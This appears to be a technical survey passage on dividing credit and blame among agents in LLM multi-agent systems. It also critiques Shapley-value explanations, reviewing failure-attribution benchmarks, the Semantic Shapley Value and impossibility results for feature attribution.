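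Variance shows most clearly how the values depend on the baseline. With a baseline of zero, agent i's value is gᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)/n, where gᵢ is the agent's score, ḡ is the average score and n is the number of agents. Suppose three agents hold opinions of 0, 5 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. The variance is 16.7, and the formula gives all of it to the agent at 10 and none to the agent at 0. If the same opinions are relabeled as −5, 0 and 5, the two extreme agents get 8.3 each. Relabeling moves the zero point but leaves the polarization unchanged, so a study of opinions should use a neutral opinion as the baseline, or the baseline with the best justification.

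A learned function adds another source of error. The study trained a neural network to reproduce the logarithm of the heat formula, and the network predicted the outcome almost perfectly on new panels, with an R² above 0.999. Taking the logarithm does not change the exact shares, because it multiplies every user's slope by the same amount at each point on the path, so the network's attributions should have matched the formula's. They were close for the full population, where the network gave the long tail 80% and the formula gave it 76%. For the same panels of visible users, however, the network gave the top two tiers 67%, while the formula gave them 48%.

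The study presents this as evidence that its findings carry over to learned outcomes, and the direction of the shift does carry over. But a difference of 19 points with a nearly perfect predictor suggests that a surrogate that predicts accurately for real populations may not have accurate slopes along the path. The network learned from panels of real users, whereas the path begins with users who have no followers, posts or replies and passes through populations unlike any in the training data. The network's output also changes so sharply near the start of the path that 30 evenly spaced steps missed the total by 39%, and the study had to concentrate its steps there.

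The study's synthetic benchmark cannot test whether the attributions are right, because its reference answer is the Aumann–Shapley value itself. It generates random features, combines them with three known formulas and measures how closely each method reproduces that value. On the formula with pairwise interactions, the path integral's error was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error and shows that the code is correct. Sampled Shapley values had an average error of 0.012. The exact Shapley value equals the Aumann–Shapley value for this formula, so that error comes entirely from using only 200 sampled orders. Leave-one-out had an error of 0.17 because it defines credit differently, giving each agent the whole of every pairwise effect instead of half.

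The benchmark also includes two methods in which a language model judges agents from the record of a run. Their scores were almost unrelated to the reference on the additive formula and slightly negatively related to it on the formula with pairwise interactions. The data were random numbers with no conversation to read, so these results are very weak evidence of how well such a judge does with a real run.

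## Reading contributions from the record of a single run

The log of a real run contains the agents' messages, their tool calls and the results, and developers usually start there when a team of agents fails. A judge reading the log only has to work out what happened, whereas imagined removal requires the judge to predict what a smaller team would have done. Most research on automating this reading concerns failure attribution, or identifying the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. A newer method, the Semantic Shapley Value, uses the log to compute the agents' shares.

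### Finding the decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the most widely used benchmark for failure attribution. The benchmark contains 184 failed runs on questions that require web research and tools. An algorithm assembled the agent teams for 126 of the runs. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team with an orchestrator and specialists for tasks such as web browsing. Three experts spent 84 hours in total marking the agent and step at fault. Before discussing their labels, they were unsure about 15 to 30% of them.

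The experts looked for the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The formal definition also allows all later actions to be corrected. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive in every failed run, because correcting it and everything after it leaves no mistakes. In practice, the experts chose the mistake that seemed most directly responsible, which is partly a matter of opinion.

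Zhang, Yin and colleagues gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways: all at once, one step at a time until the model found a mistake, or in halves, with the model repeatedly choosing the half that contained the error. Reading everything at once was best for naming the agent at fault, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Reading step by step was best for naming the step where the error occurred, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guessing. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, the model almost never found the exact step.

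The judgements were more useful in aggregate than individually. Across all the Magentic-One failures, each of the three methods attributed the most failures to the web-browsing agent, as the experts did. This is encouraging for a developer deciding which agent to improve, but it is one result from one team.

### Trained tracers and repeated runs

Labelling by hand is too slow to produce much training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, automated it using runs from six multi-agent frameworks. For each failed run, the model DeepSeek-R1 receives the correct solution and proposes a small correction to the first step, and the team continues from there. If the team still fails, the procedure tries the second step, and so on. The first step whose correction leads to success becomes the label. The procedure also corrupts single steps in successful runs and labels the corrupted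 step if the team then fails. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on more than 2,000 examples to read a log and name the agent and step responsible for the failure.

These labels may be noisy, because the agents can succeed on a second attempt by luck. Suppose three harmless steps come before the real error, and a rerun from any of them succeeds by chance three times in ten. The procedure then labels a harmless step as the error 66% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead resamples a step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, so one lucky run matters less.

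Spectrum analysis, a technique for debugging ordinary software, takes advantage of variation between runs. A piece of code that runs in most failed tests and few successful ones is suspicious. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, apply the same idea to agents with a method called FAMAS. It repeats the failed task 20 times with the unchanged team. A language model then turns each log into a list of agents, actions and resulting states, and groups entries that mean the same thing. Leaving aside a discount for repetition, the core of an action's score is

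½ × [ f/F + f/(f + s) ],

where F is the number of failed runs, f is the number of failed runs that contain the action, and s is the number of successful runs that contain it. An action that occurs in nine of ten failed runs and two of ten successful ones scores 0.86. Other factors raise the score if the action makes up much of what its agent does or recurs within the original failed run.

FAMAS leaves no agents out, but it needs many runs, and one diagnosis takes 105 minutes on average. It also needs some of the runs to succeed. If every run fails, the second fraction is 1 for every action, and the core score measures only how common the action is. Even when some runs succeed and others fail, an action can accompany failure without causing it. For example, a team that is already in trouble will probably replan more often.

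The table shows the percentage of agents and steps that each method identified correctly on Who&When. The language models worked without the correct answer to the question, while FAMAS requires knowing which of its repeated runs succeeded.

| Method | Agent, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, generated teams | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
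| GPT-4o, all at once | 51.1 | 53.4 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0 | 32.8 | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1 | 50.0 | 38.8 | 19.0 |
| AgenTracer | 63.7 | 63.8 | 37.3 | 20.7 |
| FAMAS | 55.6 | 62.1 | 23.8 | 41.4 |

Training clearly helped the small model, which found only 5.6% and 3.4% of the steps beforehand. But AgenTracer's advantage over much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro is less impressive than its headline lead of up to 18.18%. On the Magentic-One runs, it found 12 of the 58 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 found 11. On the generated teams, Claude did slightly better. AgenTracer's lead in naming the agent is more convincing.

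FAMAS has the best result for steps on Magentic-One, but its task may be easier. If an agent makes the same bad web search at steps 3 and 21, FAMAS can treat both as one action, so it doesn't have to choose between them. Across all 184 runs, it correctly identified 57.6% of the agents and 29.3% of the actions.

### What the log has to contain

The logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but not everything they read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases, a developer could not reliably find the fault from these logs. For example, if an agent fails to use a document, the logs may not show whether the agent overlooked it or the system never passed it on.

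The TraceElephant benchmark records each agent's full input as well as its output. It contains 220 failed runs from Magentic-One, Captain-Agent (which assembles a team for each task) and SWE-Agent (a single programming agent whose functional components are treated as separate agents). Given the task's correct answer and the complete log, a judge that could look up individual entries identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, its accuracy fell to 54% for agents and 17% for steps. When the judge could also rerun the system from a suspicious step, it identified the right step in 33.3% of cases, only six more runs than before.

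Early errors were especially hard to find. In Magentic-One, the judge found 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of the run and 52% of those in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a mistake such as a poor division of the task may not show until later work fails.

Later results confirm that the exact step is hard to find. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) collects 1,140 failed runs in which a median of 48 steps follow the original error. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of five existing methods found the exact step in 13.2% of the runs, and a new method that reorganizes the log found it in 24.1%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When among the methods it compares, but all of them were still markedly better at naming the agent than the step. According to *CoLFA*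 (2026), methods that investigate suspicious steps one by one use more tokens for relatively limited gains in accuracy.

*AgentTrace* does not use a language model for the diagnosis. It builds a causal graph from the log and works backwards from the point where the error appears. It was fast and accurate on scenarios designed to resemble common failures, but these may be easier to diagnose than real failures. For now, a developer can use these methods to decide where to start reading the log, but should not rely on them to identify the faulty step.

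### One culprit or several shares

Even a perfect failure attribution method would not divide the outcome among the agents. Suppose a researcher invents a fact, a verifier misses it, and the team gives a wrong answer. Under the Who&When definition, the researcher made the decisive error because its mistake came first. TraceElephant instead attributes the failure to the step at which it became inevitable. That step is the verifier's, because the team could still have recovered until then.

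If the players are corrections to the two agents' actions, the Shapley value splits the responsibility equally, whether either correction alone would rescue the run, as here, or the team has two separate faults and needs both corrections. In the second case, AgenTracer's procedure would find no step to label unless a rerun succeeded by luck, because no single correction rescues the run. Its training data therefore probably contain too few failures in which several faults combine.

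Some recent work allows for more than one fault. When the benchmark lists several agents or steps as correct answers, *RecordRoute* (2026) accepts any of them. *FALAT* (2026) uses a language model to distinguish the step that introduced an error from steps that passed it on, only showed its effects, or contributed but were not sufficient on their own. Neither method measures how much each step contributed.

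A developer who only wants to repair the team may not need such a measure, or even need to know the original cause. *ReplayRCA* (2026) judges a diagnosis by replacing the suspected action and checking whether the outcome improves. It notes that the most effective place to intervene need not be where the failure began. In the example, a better verifier might prevent many failures that start with different researchers.

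It can also help to ask what kind of failure occurred instead of who caused it. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, distinguishes 14 types. It draws on 1,642 runs from seven frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). The types form three groups, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes as follows:

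- System design issues, such as breaking the task's specifications or having no rule for when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input.
- Poor verification of intermediate or final results.

Failures in the second group are often hard to assign to one agent. If one agent describes a file ambiguously and another opens the wrong file, the fault lies in the exchange between them. Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), conclude that better models alone will not prevent every type of failure, because some result from how the team is organized. Their taxonomy also reflects the systems they studied, in which agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some types, such as loss of conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context.

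### The Semantic Shapley Value

Failure attribution starts from a failure, so it cannot identify which agents made a successful answer good. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu use the log of one run to divide the team's score among the agents. Their method applies to answers graded with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no items, each worth some points.

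For each item that the team satisfied, a language model finds the statement that earned the points and traces it back through the log. An agent may have introduced a statement, carried it over from an earlier message or derived it from several others. The model records these relations as links in a graph, and each link belongs to the agent that made it. The method uses the graph to find which sets of agents suffice to produce the scored statement. It drops any set that contains a smaller sufficient set, since the extra agents are redundant. A coalition earns the points if it contains one of the remaining sets, and the method divides the points among the agents according to the Shapley value of this game.

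The paper illustrates this with five agents:

- A provides a background fact.
- B provides the key evidence.
- C rewrites B's evidence as a prompt.
- D writes a summary from A's fact and B's evidence.
- E uses B's evidence to write the statement that earns the points.

The language model may find two routes to the scored statement, one through B and E and another through B, C and E. The method drops the second because B and E suffice. B and E are both necessary, so they get one half each, and A, C and D get nothing. D's summary may be accurate and well written, but it did not lead to any points.

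The example counts B's introduction of the evidence as a link. The formal definition of the graph omits links for newly introduced statements, so applying the definition literally would give E all the points. The example is clearly closer to what the method is meant to do.

If there are several routes and none is redundant, the shares become unequal. In another of the paper's examples, a diagnosis is worth 10 points, and agents A and B can reach it together or C can reach it alone. When the agents join in random order, A and B both join before C in a third of the orders, and C completes the diagnosis in the rest. C therefore gets 6.67 points, and A and B get 1.67 each.

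### Comparison with the classical value

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu prove that their shares equal the classical Shapley shares if the score depends only on which agents take part and not on the order in which they act, the log shows all the relevant sources, and no agent's text hides or overrides another's. The proof calculates the classical shares from the value function derived from the graph. It therefore shows that the method divides that function correctly, but not that a smaller team would achieve the value the graph gives it.

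A log shows which agent supplied a statement, but not which agent would have supplied it otherwise. If a reviewer points out a bug that the coder would have found anyway, the correction is credited to the reviewer in the graph, but rerunning the team without the reviewer would show no loss.

The main test avoids this problem. Three agents independently answered different parts of medical questions from HealthBench, a benchmark graded with rubrics, and the system merged their answers. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu computed the exact Shapley values for 50 cases by scoring all seven non-empty combinations of agents. They compared these values with their own method, leave-one-out scores and a language model that estimated the shares directly:

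| Method | Rank correlation | Total error in points | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1 | 0 | 95.9 |
| Semantic Shapley Value | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 |
| Language model as judge | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 |

A correlation of 0.814 means the method put about 91% of the pairs of agents in the right order, ignoring ties. It used 85.7% fewer calls than the exact calculation. With four agents, the reduction rose to 93.3%, but the correlation fell to 0.665. That was still higher than the judge's 0.499 and leave-one-out's 0.443.

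These results show that tracing each rubric item works much better than asking a model for the shares directly. But the agents never read one another's messages, so the test mostly required identifying which agent's answer satisfied each item. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu also excluded rubric items on which the grader contradicted itself. In a sample of 15 cases, this happened for 22% of the items on at least one combination of agents, so the method would probably be less accurate in ordinary use.

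The language model's mistakes often came from missing another way to earn the same points. In one case, two agents each identified a probable skin infection, and either answer would have earned 7 points. The model rated the second agent's diagnosis as too definite to satisfy the item, so the first agent got all the credit.

### How far to trust the graph

The contributions depend on the graph, which a language model draws from the text. To check it, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu selected 160 links from other workflows, deleted the supporting statements and had the agent write its message again. In 149 cases, the linked statement disappeared or became much less likely, while rewording the context without changing its content had almost no effect. This is good evidence for the links that the model found, but the test does not measure how many links it missed.

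Different models also produce very different graphs. When Jiang, Zhu and Zhu replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with each of four other models, three of the new graphs shared less than 10% of their links with the original. The agents' rankings were much more stable, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.96, partly because models that split the same reasoning into different statements can still link it to the same agent. The graph is therefore more useful for ranking agents than for explaining in detail how the team reached its answer.

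In a second experiment, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu tested whether the agents with large shares were also the ones whose errors did the most damage. The four workflows summarized meetings, answered numerical questions, applied legal rules and gave medical safety advice, with 50 cases each. They inserted false content into one agent's work at a time and measured how much the team's score fell. The average rank correlation between the shares and the losses was 0.612 for weak errors and 0.868 for both medium and strong ones. When they removed agents instead, the correlation was 0.810.

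These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each is based on a single ranking of five agents, using averages over the 50 cases. In every workflow, the fifth agent only passed the text on, so its share and the loss it caused were both zero or very close to it. Without that agent, the average correlation for medium errors falls from 0.868 to 0.75. The shares seem to identify important agents, but four short rankings cannot establish how reliably they do so.

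### Little content, much control

An agent's share of credit can differ widely from its effect on the team. In the workflow for medical safety advice, the agent that wrote the recommended next step had 22% of the semantic credit, but removing it accounted for 78% of the combined losses from removing each agent in turn.

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu found a more extreme version of this in a workflow where several specialists worked in parallel and a final agent merged and formatted their results. The final agent added almost no content, so its share was very low. But disrupting its work, even with a small formatting or merging error, could make the team's score collapse. In a chain of five agents, sabotaging almost any agent did serious damage, and this included the last two, which had low shares. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu call this a mismatch between capability, meaning the content an agent contributes, and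 privilege, meaning its control over the result.

The low share accurately describes a run in which the final agent did its job and the specialists supplied the content. But an agent that distorts the answer can do more harm than its normal work does good, because it can destroy what all the other agents contributed. A developer who wants to know where a team is vulnerable should therefore test how errors by each agent affect the result, including agents that contribute almost nothing to the content.

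## What the axioms guarantee about an explanation

Papers on attribution often argue that Shapley shares are faithful because they satisfy the axioms, as Tang and colleagues do for simulated crises. This argument comes from research on explaining single models, where the players are features, such as a loan applicant's income. A very popular tool there is SHAP, which scores features with Shapley values. According to *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026), researchers widely invoke the axioms to justify these scores. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) quote an explicit version of the argument from a 2010 paper: the axioms together ensure that any effect a feature has on the output will appear in its score.

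Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. A good attribution satisfies efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the null-player axiom.
2. For a given value function, only the Shapley value satisfies all four.
3. Shapley shares therefore explain the outcome faithfully.

The second step is a theorem, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves the version that applies to model features. But even if the first step were beyond dispute, the conclusion would not follow without another premise, that some list of one number per player explains the outcome faithfully. None of the axioms implies this, so the only candidate the theorem leaves could still be a poor explanation.

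Efficiency guarantees that the shares add up to the right total only for the full team. In the programming team, the shares of the researcher (0.183), the coder (0.683) and the reviewer (0.133) add up to the full team's success rate of 1, but they don't match the success rates of smaller teams. The coder's share is 0.683, but it solves only 0.4 of the tasks alone. The researcher's and reviewer's shares add up to 0.317, but the two solve no tasks without the coder.

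### Why should an explanation add up?

Payments have to add up because they divide a fixed sum, but this reason does not apply to explanations, which distribute nothing. *Feature Importance* (2023) argues that there is no clear reason to expect importance to be additive when features interact, or to make it depend on every smaller model, and questions what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) likewise objects that the size of a Shapley value does not correspond to any tangible property, such as the percentage of variance explained.

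Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, add that people explain why an event happened instead of something else by picking out a few causes, and rarely by dividing the event among all of its causes. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, beetles grow long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. Lipton prefers the temperature as the explanation because it is necessary for long wings, while neither mutation is. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference fundamentally at odds with splitting the outcome among the temperature and both mutations.

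The conflict is real but smaller than they suggest. For a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley value gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, so it ranks the temperature first, as Lipton does. For a beetle with only one mutation, it gives the temperature and the mutation 1/2 each, though Lipton would still prefer the temperature.

Sundararajan and Najmi defend efficiency on the grounds that anyone who wants to apportion the whole difference between an outcome and a baseline is already asking for numbers that add up to that difference. This is a good argument, but it justifies the axiom only for people who want to divide the outcome, not for a developer deciding which agents to keep.

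The axioms can do harm when Shapley values are used to choose which agents to keep. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) make this argument about choosing a model's features in *Shapley values for feature selection*. Suppose agents A and B are duplicates, either of which solves 60% of the tasks, and agent D solves another 25%. The Shapley shares are 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.25 for D. A developer who can keep only two agents and picks those with the largest shares gets both duplicates and a success rate of 60%, whereas A and D would solve 85%. Symmetry requires the duplicates to have equal shares, so no rule that obeys it can rank one of them above D and the other below.

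### The least innocent axiom

Linearity has the weakest intuitive support. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein that calls it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and the null-player axiom. Without linearity, other rules also satisfy the remaining axioms. Under one such rule, each player that adds the same amount to every coalition receives that amount, and the other players split the rest equally. In the programming team, each agent's contribution depends on which others are present, so all three would receive 1/3.

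Kumar and colleagues concede that linearity is needed to exclude that undesirable rule for simple additive models, but they argue that the Shapley value is just as uninformative about models that multiply. If a model multiplies independent features that each average 0, every feature gets the same score whatever its value. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. Yet raising the first input by 1 adds only 0.1 to the output, while raising the second by 1 adds 10. The equal scores do make sense if the question is how much the output would change if one input were set to its average, since doing this to either input would reduce the output to 0.

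Defenders of the Shapley value can also do without linearity. *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) describes a result by the economist Peyton Young, that the Shapley value is the only rule satisfying efficiency, symmetry and marginality. Marginality means that a player's share depends only on its own marginal contributions. Suppose the coder gets worse, so that every team with a coder solves 0.3 less than before. The researcher still adds the same amount to each team, so its Shapley share stays at 0.183. Under equal division, its share would fall from 0.333 to 0.233, even though only the coder changed. Marginality is therefore much easier to defend than linearity as a condition on explanations.

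Fryer and colleagues discuss another replacement, balanced contributions, which together with efficiency makes the other three axioms unnecessary. It requires that any two players gain equally from each other's presence. Removing the coder would lower the researcher's share from 0.183 to 0, and removing the researcher would lower the coder's share by the same amount, from 0.683 to 0.5.

Symmetry is harder to replace. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the original SHAP paper was wrong to call it redundant in Young's result. A rule that credits each agent with what it adds in one fixed joining order satisfies the remaining conditions, but if two agents are both needed, it gives all the credit to the one that joins second. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops symmetry to take account of which features cause which.

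Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise a newer objection to linearity in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*. They rank players by share, add them to a coalition one at a time from the top, and total the coalition's values at each step. A good ranking gives a high total. They found two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking is the best possible, but adding the two games together produces a game in which it is the worst possible. A random search found such examples instantly.

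This objection applies directly to agents, because it concerns players that can be left out, as agents can. A developer relies on linearity in this way when they average each agent's shares over two kinds of tasks and then build a smaller team from the top of the combined ranking. The example may overstate the danger, since its values jump between −10 and 9 as players join, and success rates are usually less erratic.

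Li and colleagues propose choosing scores so that the sum of the members' scores, plus a constant, is as close as possible to v(S) across all coalitions S. Their method gives up both linearity and efficiency. They attribute the problem to the many changes in a value function that leave every Shapley share the same. But a team of three has seven nonempty coalitions and only three shares, so any three-number summary of the coalition values loses information, whether or not the rule is linear.

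### One theorem, many value functions

The four axioms determine a unique attribution only once v is fixed. Sundararajan and Najmi list several ways to define v for the same model and prediction. Researchers have retrained the model without the missing features, averaged its output over similar examples, or replaced the missing features with baseline values. The resulting attributions differ so much that Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness theorem "meaningless" as a reason to prefer any one definition.

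They also show that the axioms can hold for v but fail for the model. For example, a model might square the feature y and ignore the feature x. In nearly all the data, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. In one rare example, both features are 5 and the output is 25. A common choice of v is the average output over all examples that match the known features. Knowing either x or y is enough to identify the rare example, so whichever comes first in a joining order gets the whole difference of 22.5. Each feature therefore receives 11.25, although the model never uses x. The null-player axiom still holds because x changes v, but it doesn't guarantee that a feature the model ignores receives zero.

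Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model to predict the progression of diabetes. Seven of its ten features had no influence on the output, but this method gave them nonzero scores too. Sundararajan and Najmi keep Shapley values but recommend replacing missing features with baseline values, which guarantees that an unused feature scores 0.

Kumar and colleagues describe a problem with that choice too. If a third feature is always the product of the first two, replacing it alone creates an input that could never occur, and the model's answer to it may be meaningless. They cite Slack and others, who exploited this by building models that discriminate on real inputs but behave fairly on the artificial ones, so that SHAP made them look fair.

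Further axioms do not settle the matter either. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the baseline method is the only one that satisfies a longer list of conditions, and that Integrated Gradients is the only one that satisfies another. The lists differ in one condition. The baseline method's list requires that if increasing a feature can never lower the output, increasing it never lowers its score. The list for Integrated Gradients instead requires that when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, it is divided among them in proportion to their values. For example, if the inputs are 5 and 1 and the output is the cube of their sum, 216, the baseline method gives them scores of 170 and 46, and Integrated Gradients gives them 180 and 36.

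Part of this problem goes away when agents can actually be removed. If a developer runs every smaller team, v is the measured behaviour of the system, so an agent that changes nothing in any team correctly gets a share of 0. If the developer estimates v from old logs instead, the problem with x returns. Suppose a router calls an idle agent only for easy tasks. Teams with that agent will have succeeded more often in the logs, and it will get credit because its tasks were easy.

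The trick with artificial inputs has a counterpart in multi-agent systems. Fallback code, like the script that stands in for a missing orchestrator, runs only when an agent is absent, so it changes the shares without affecting the full team. Even when the effect of removing an agent is measured, someone must still choose what replaces it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that faithfulness varies with the value function, because each value function defines a different intervention.

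### An irrelevant feature with the highest score

Marques-Silva and Huang use exact calculations to challenge the faithfulness of Shapley values. One of their classifiers has four binary features and outputs 1 only if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), it outputs 0.

As long as the last three features, x₂, x₃ and x₄, are all 0, changing x₁ doesn't affect the output, but changing any one of those three switches it to 1. Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant if it belongs to a set of features whose values guarantee the output and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. The only such set here consists of x₂, x₃ and x₄, so x₁ is irrelevant.

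To compute the Shapley values, they define v(S) as the average output when the features in S keep their values and the others vary at random. The table shows what fixing x₁ at 0 adds:

| Other features already fixed | Average output before | Average output after | Change | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| Any one | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Any two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
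| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The weighted sum gives the irrelevant feature a score of 0.172. Each of the other three features gets −0.120, so the irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value. The four scores add up to −3/16, the difference between the actual output and the average output, as the efficiency axiom requires.

Marques-Silva and Huang also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input. This percentage makes the problem look more common than it is, because each function has 16 inputs and one bad case is enough. The 105,184 cases they found are about 10% of all combinations of function and input. An irrelevant feature had the highest score in only 1,664 cases, or 0.2% of all combinations. Huang and Marques-Silva prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for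 Explainability* (2023) that the problem occurs for functions with any number of variables, and they show in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that a relevant feature can also score 0.

Defenders reply that relevance and Shapley values may measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that it is hard to see what the scores could then mean without misleading people, and that early advocates had promised a score of 0 for any feature with no influence on the prediction. The first point goes too far, because the score of x₁ has a clear meaning. On average, learning that x₁ is 0 makes an output of 1 more likely for someone who does not yet know all the other features. But the score does not describe what determined the output for this input, and most people reading a list of important features would assume that it does.

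To repair this, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) keeps the Shapley formula but proposes several new value functions. The conceptually simplest one gives a set of features the value 1 if fixing them guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the example, x₂, x₃ and x₄ then receive 1/3 each and x₁ receives 0. The Semantic Shapley Value has the same form, since a coalition scores only if it contains a sufficient set of agents. The drawback is that a set of features that makes the prediction almost certain still gets the value 0, the same as an empty set. Other repairs also start from the smallest sufficient sets but combine them by rules other than Shapley's.

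In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed". *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the flaws solely to the choice of value function. This in effect accepts Shapley's theorem but rejects the inference that values satisfying its axioms must be good explanations.

The pattern can also arise with agents that a developer actually removes. Suppose a generalist solves 80% of the tasks alone. Three specialists together solve all of them, but any one or two of them add nothing. The generalist's share is 0.6, because it adds 0.8 unless all three specialists come before it, and each specialist's share is 0.133. Removing the generalist from the full team doesn't change the success rate, while removing a specialist lowers it by 0.2. The generalist's large share correctly reflects how useful it would be in an incomplete team, but it is misleading as an explanation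 of why the full team succeeds.

### What no efficient and linear score can reveal

The objections so far rely on particular examples. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit on what people can learn from such scores about how a model would respond if a feature changed.

Kumar and colleagues describe a model with one feature, x, and the output 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. At x = 1 the output is 2, so the feature's Shapley value is +2. The output peaks there, so moving x in either direction lowers it, although someone might conclude from the positive value that a higher x would raise the output further.

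The theorem generalizes this case under three assumptions:

- The method is efficient and linear. Linearity here means only that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends on its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify.
- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
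- The possible models include ones that behave in any specified way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for this.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit on using only the scores to decide between any two ways the model might behave near the input, such as rising or falling with the feature. The sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of a correct decision in the two cases, each for the least favourable model. They add up to at most 1, which is what tossing a coin achieves.

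The proof shows that the score can be chosen independently of how the model behaves near the input. With one feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, efficiency makes the score f(1) − f(0). The curve of f can have any shape near 1 and then bend on the way to 0 so that the score takes any value. Two models can therefore have the same score even if they behave in opposite ways near 1, and different scores even if they behave identically there.

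The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also give evidence that the scores can mislead in less extreme cases. For a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the score points in the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the scores to judge whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

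The theorem still allows reliable answers in some cases. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. A gradient reliably answers questions about very small changes. For larger changes, one can run the model repeatedly with different inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a reasonably smooth model is sensitive to any of ten features, with no false alarms and more than 90% of real sensitivities detected. They recommend stating the task before choosing a method that addresses it directly.

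### From features to agents

The theorem applies to agents described by continuous features if the outcome comes from a flexible learned model, such as the neural network trained on Bluesky data in *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems*. A high score for a user in that network need not mean that the outcome would rise if the user posted a little more. The theorem does not apply to an agent that is either present or absent, because its presence cannot vary slightly.

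For agents that are present or absent, the closest equivalent is whether we can tell from the shares what removing an agent would do. In general we cannot, as the two-agent games with equal shares show. With three or more agents and no restriction on v, we can construct a value function with any combination of shares and leave-one-out scores.

A share of 0 can also mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to 0 to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the result. The null-player axiom gives a share of 0 to a player with no effect, but a player that has an effect can also get 0. Suppose agent A solves 20% of the tasks alone, agent B solves 80%, and together they solve 60% because A distracts B. A adds 20 percentage points if it joins first and subtracts 20 if it joins second, so its share is 0. Yet removing A would raise the team's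 success rate from 60% to 80%.

The practical consequences are milder for agents than for features. To compute exact shares, a developer has to measure every coalition, including the full team minus each agent in turn, so the effect of removing any one agent is already in the data. It would be a mistake to keep only the shares and discard the coalition values.

Another impossibility result applies only partly to agent teams. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. Equally accurate models can rely on different features in a correlated pair, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between models. A developer with a single team does not have to reconcile rankings from different models. If two agents are duplicates, a tie between them is accurate,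 and the symmetry axiom guarantees it.

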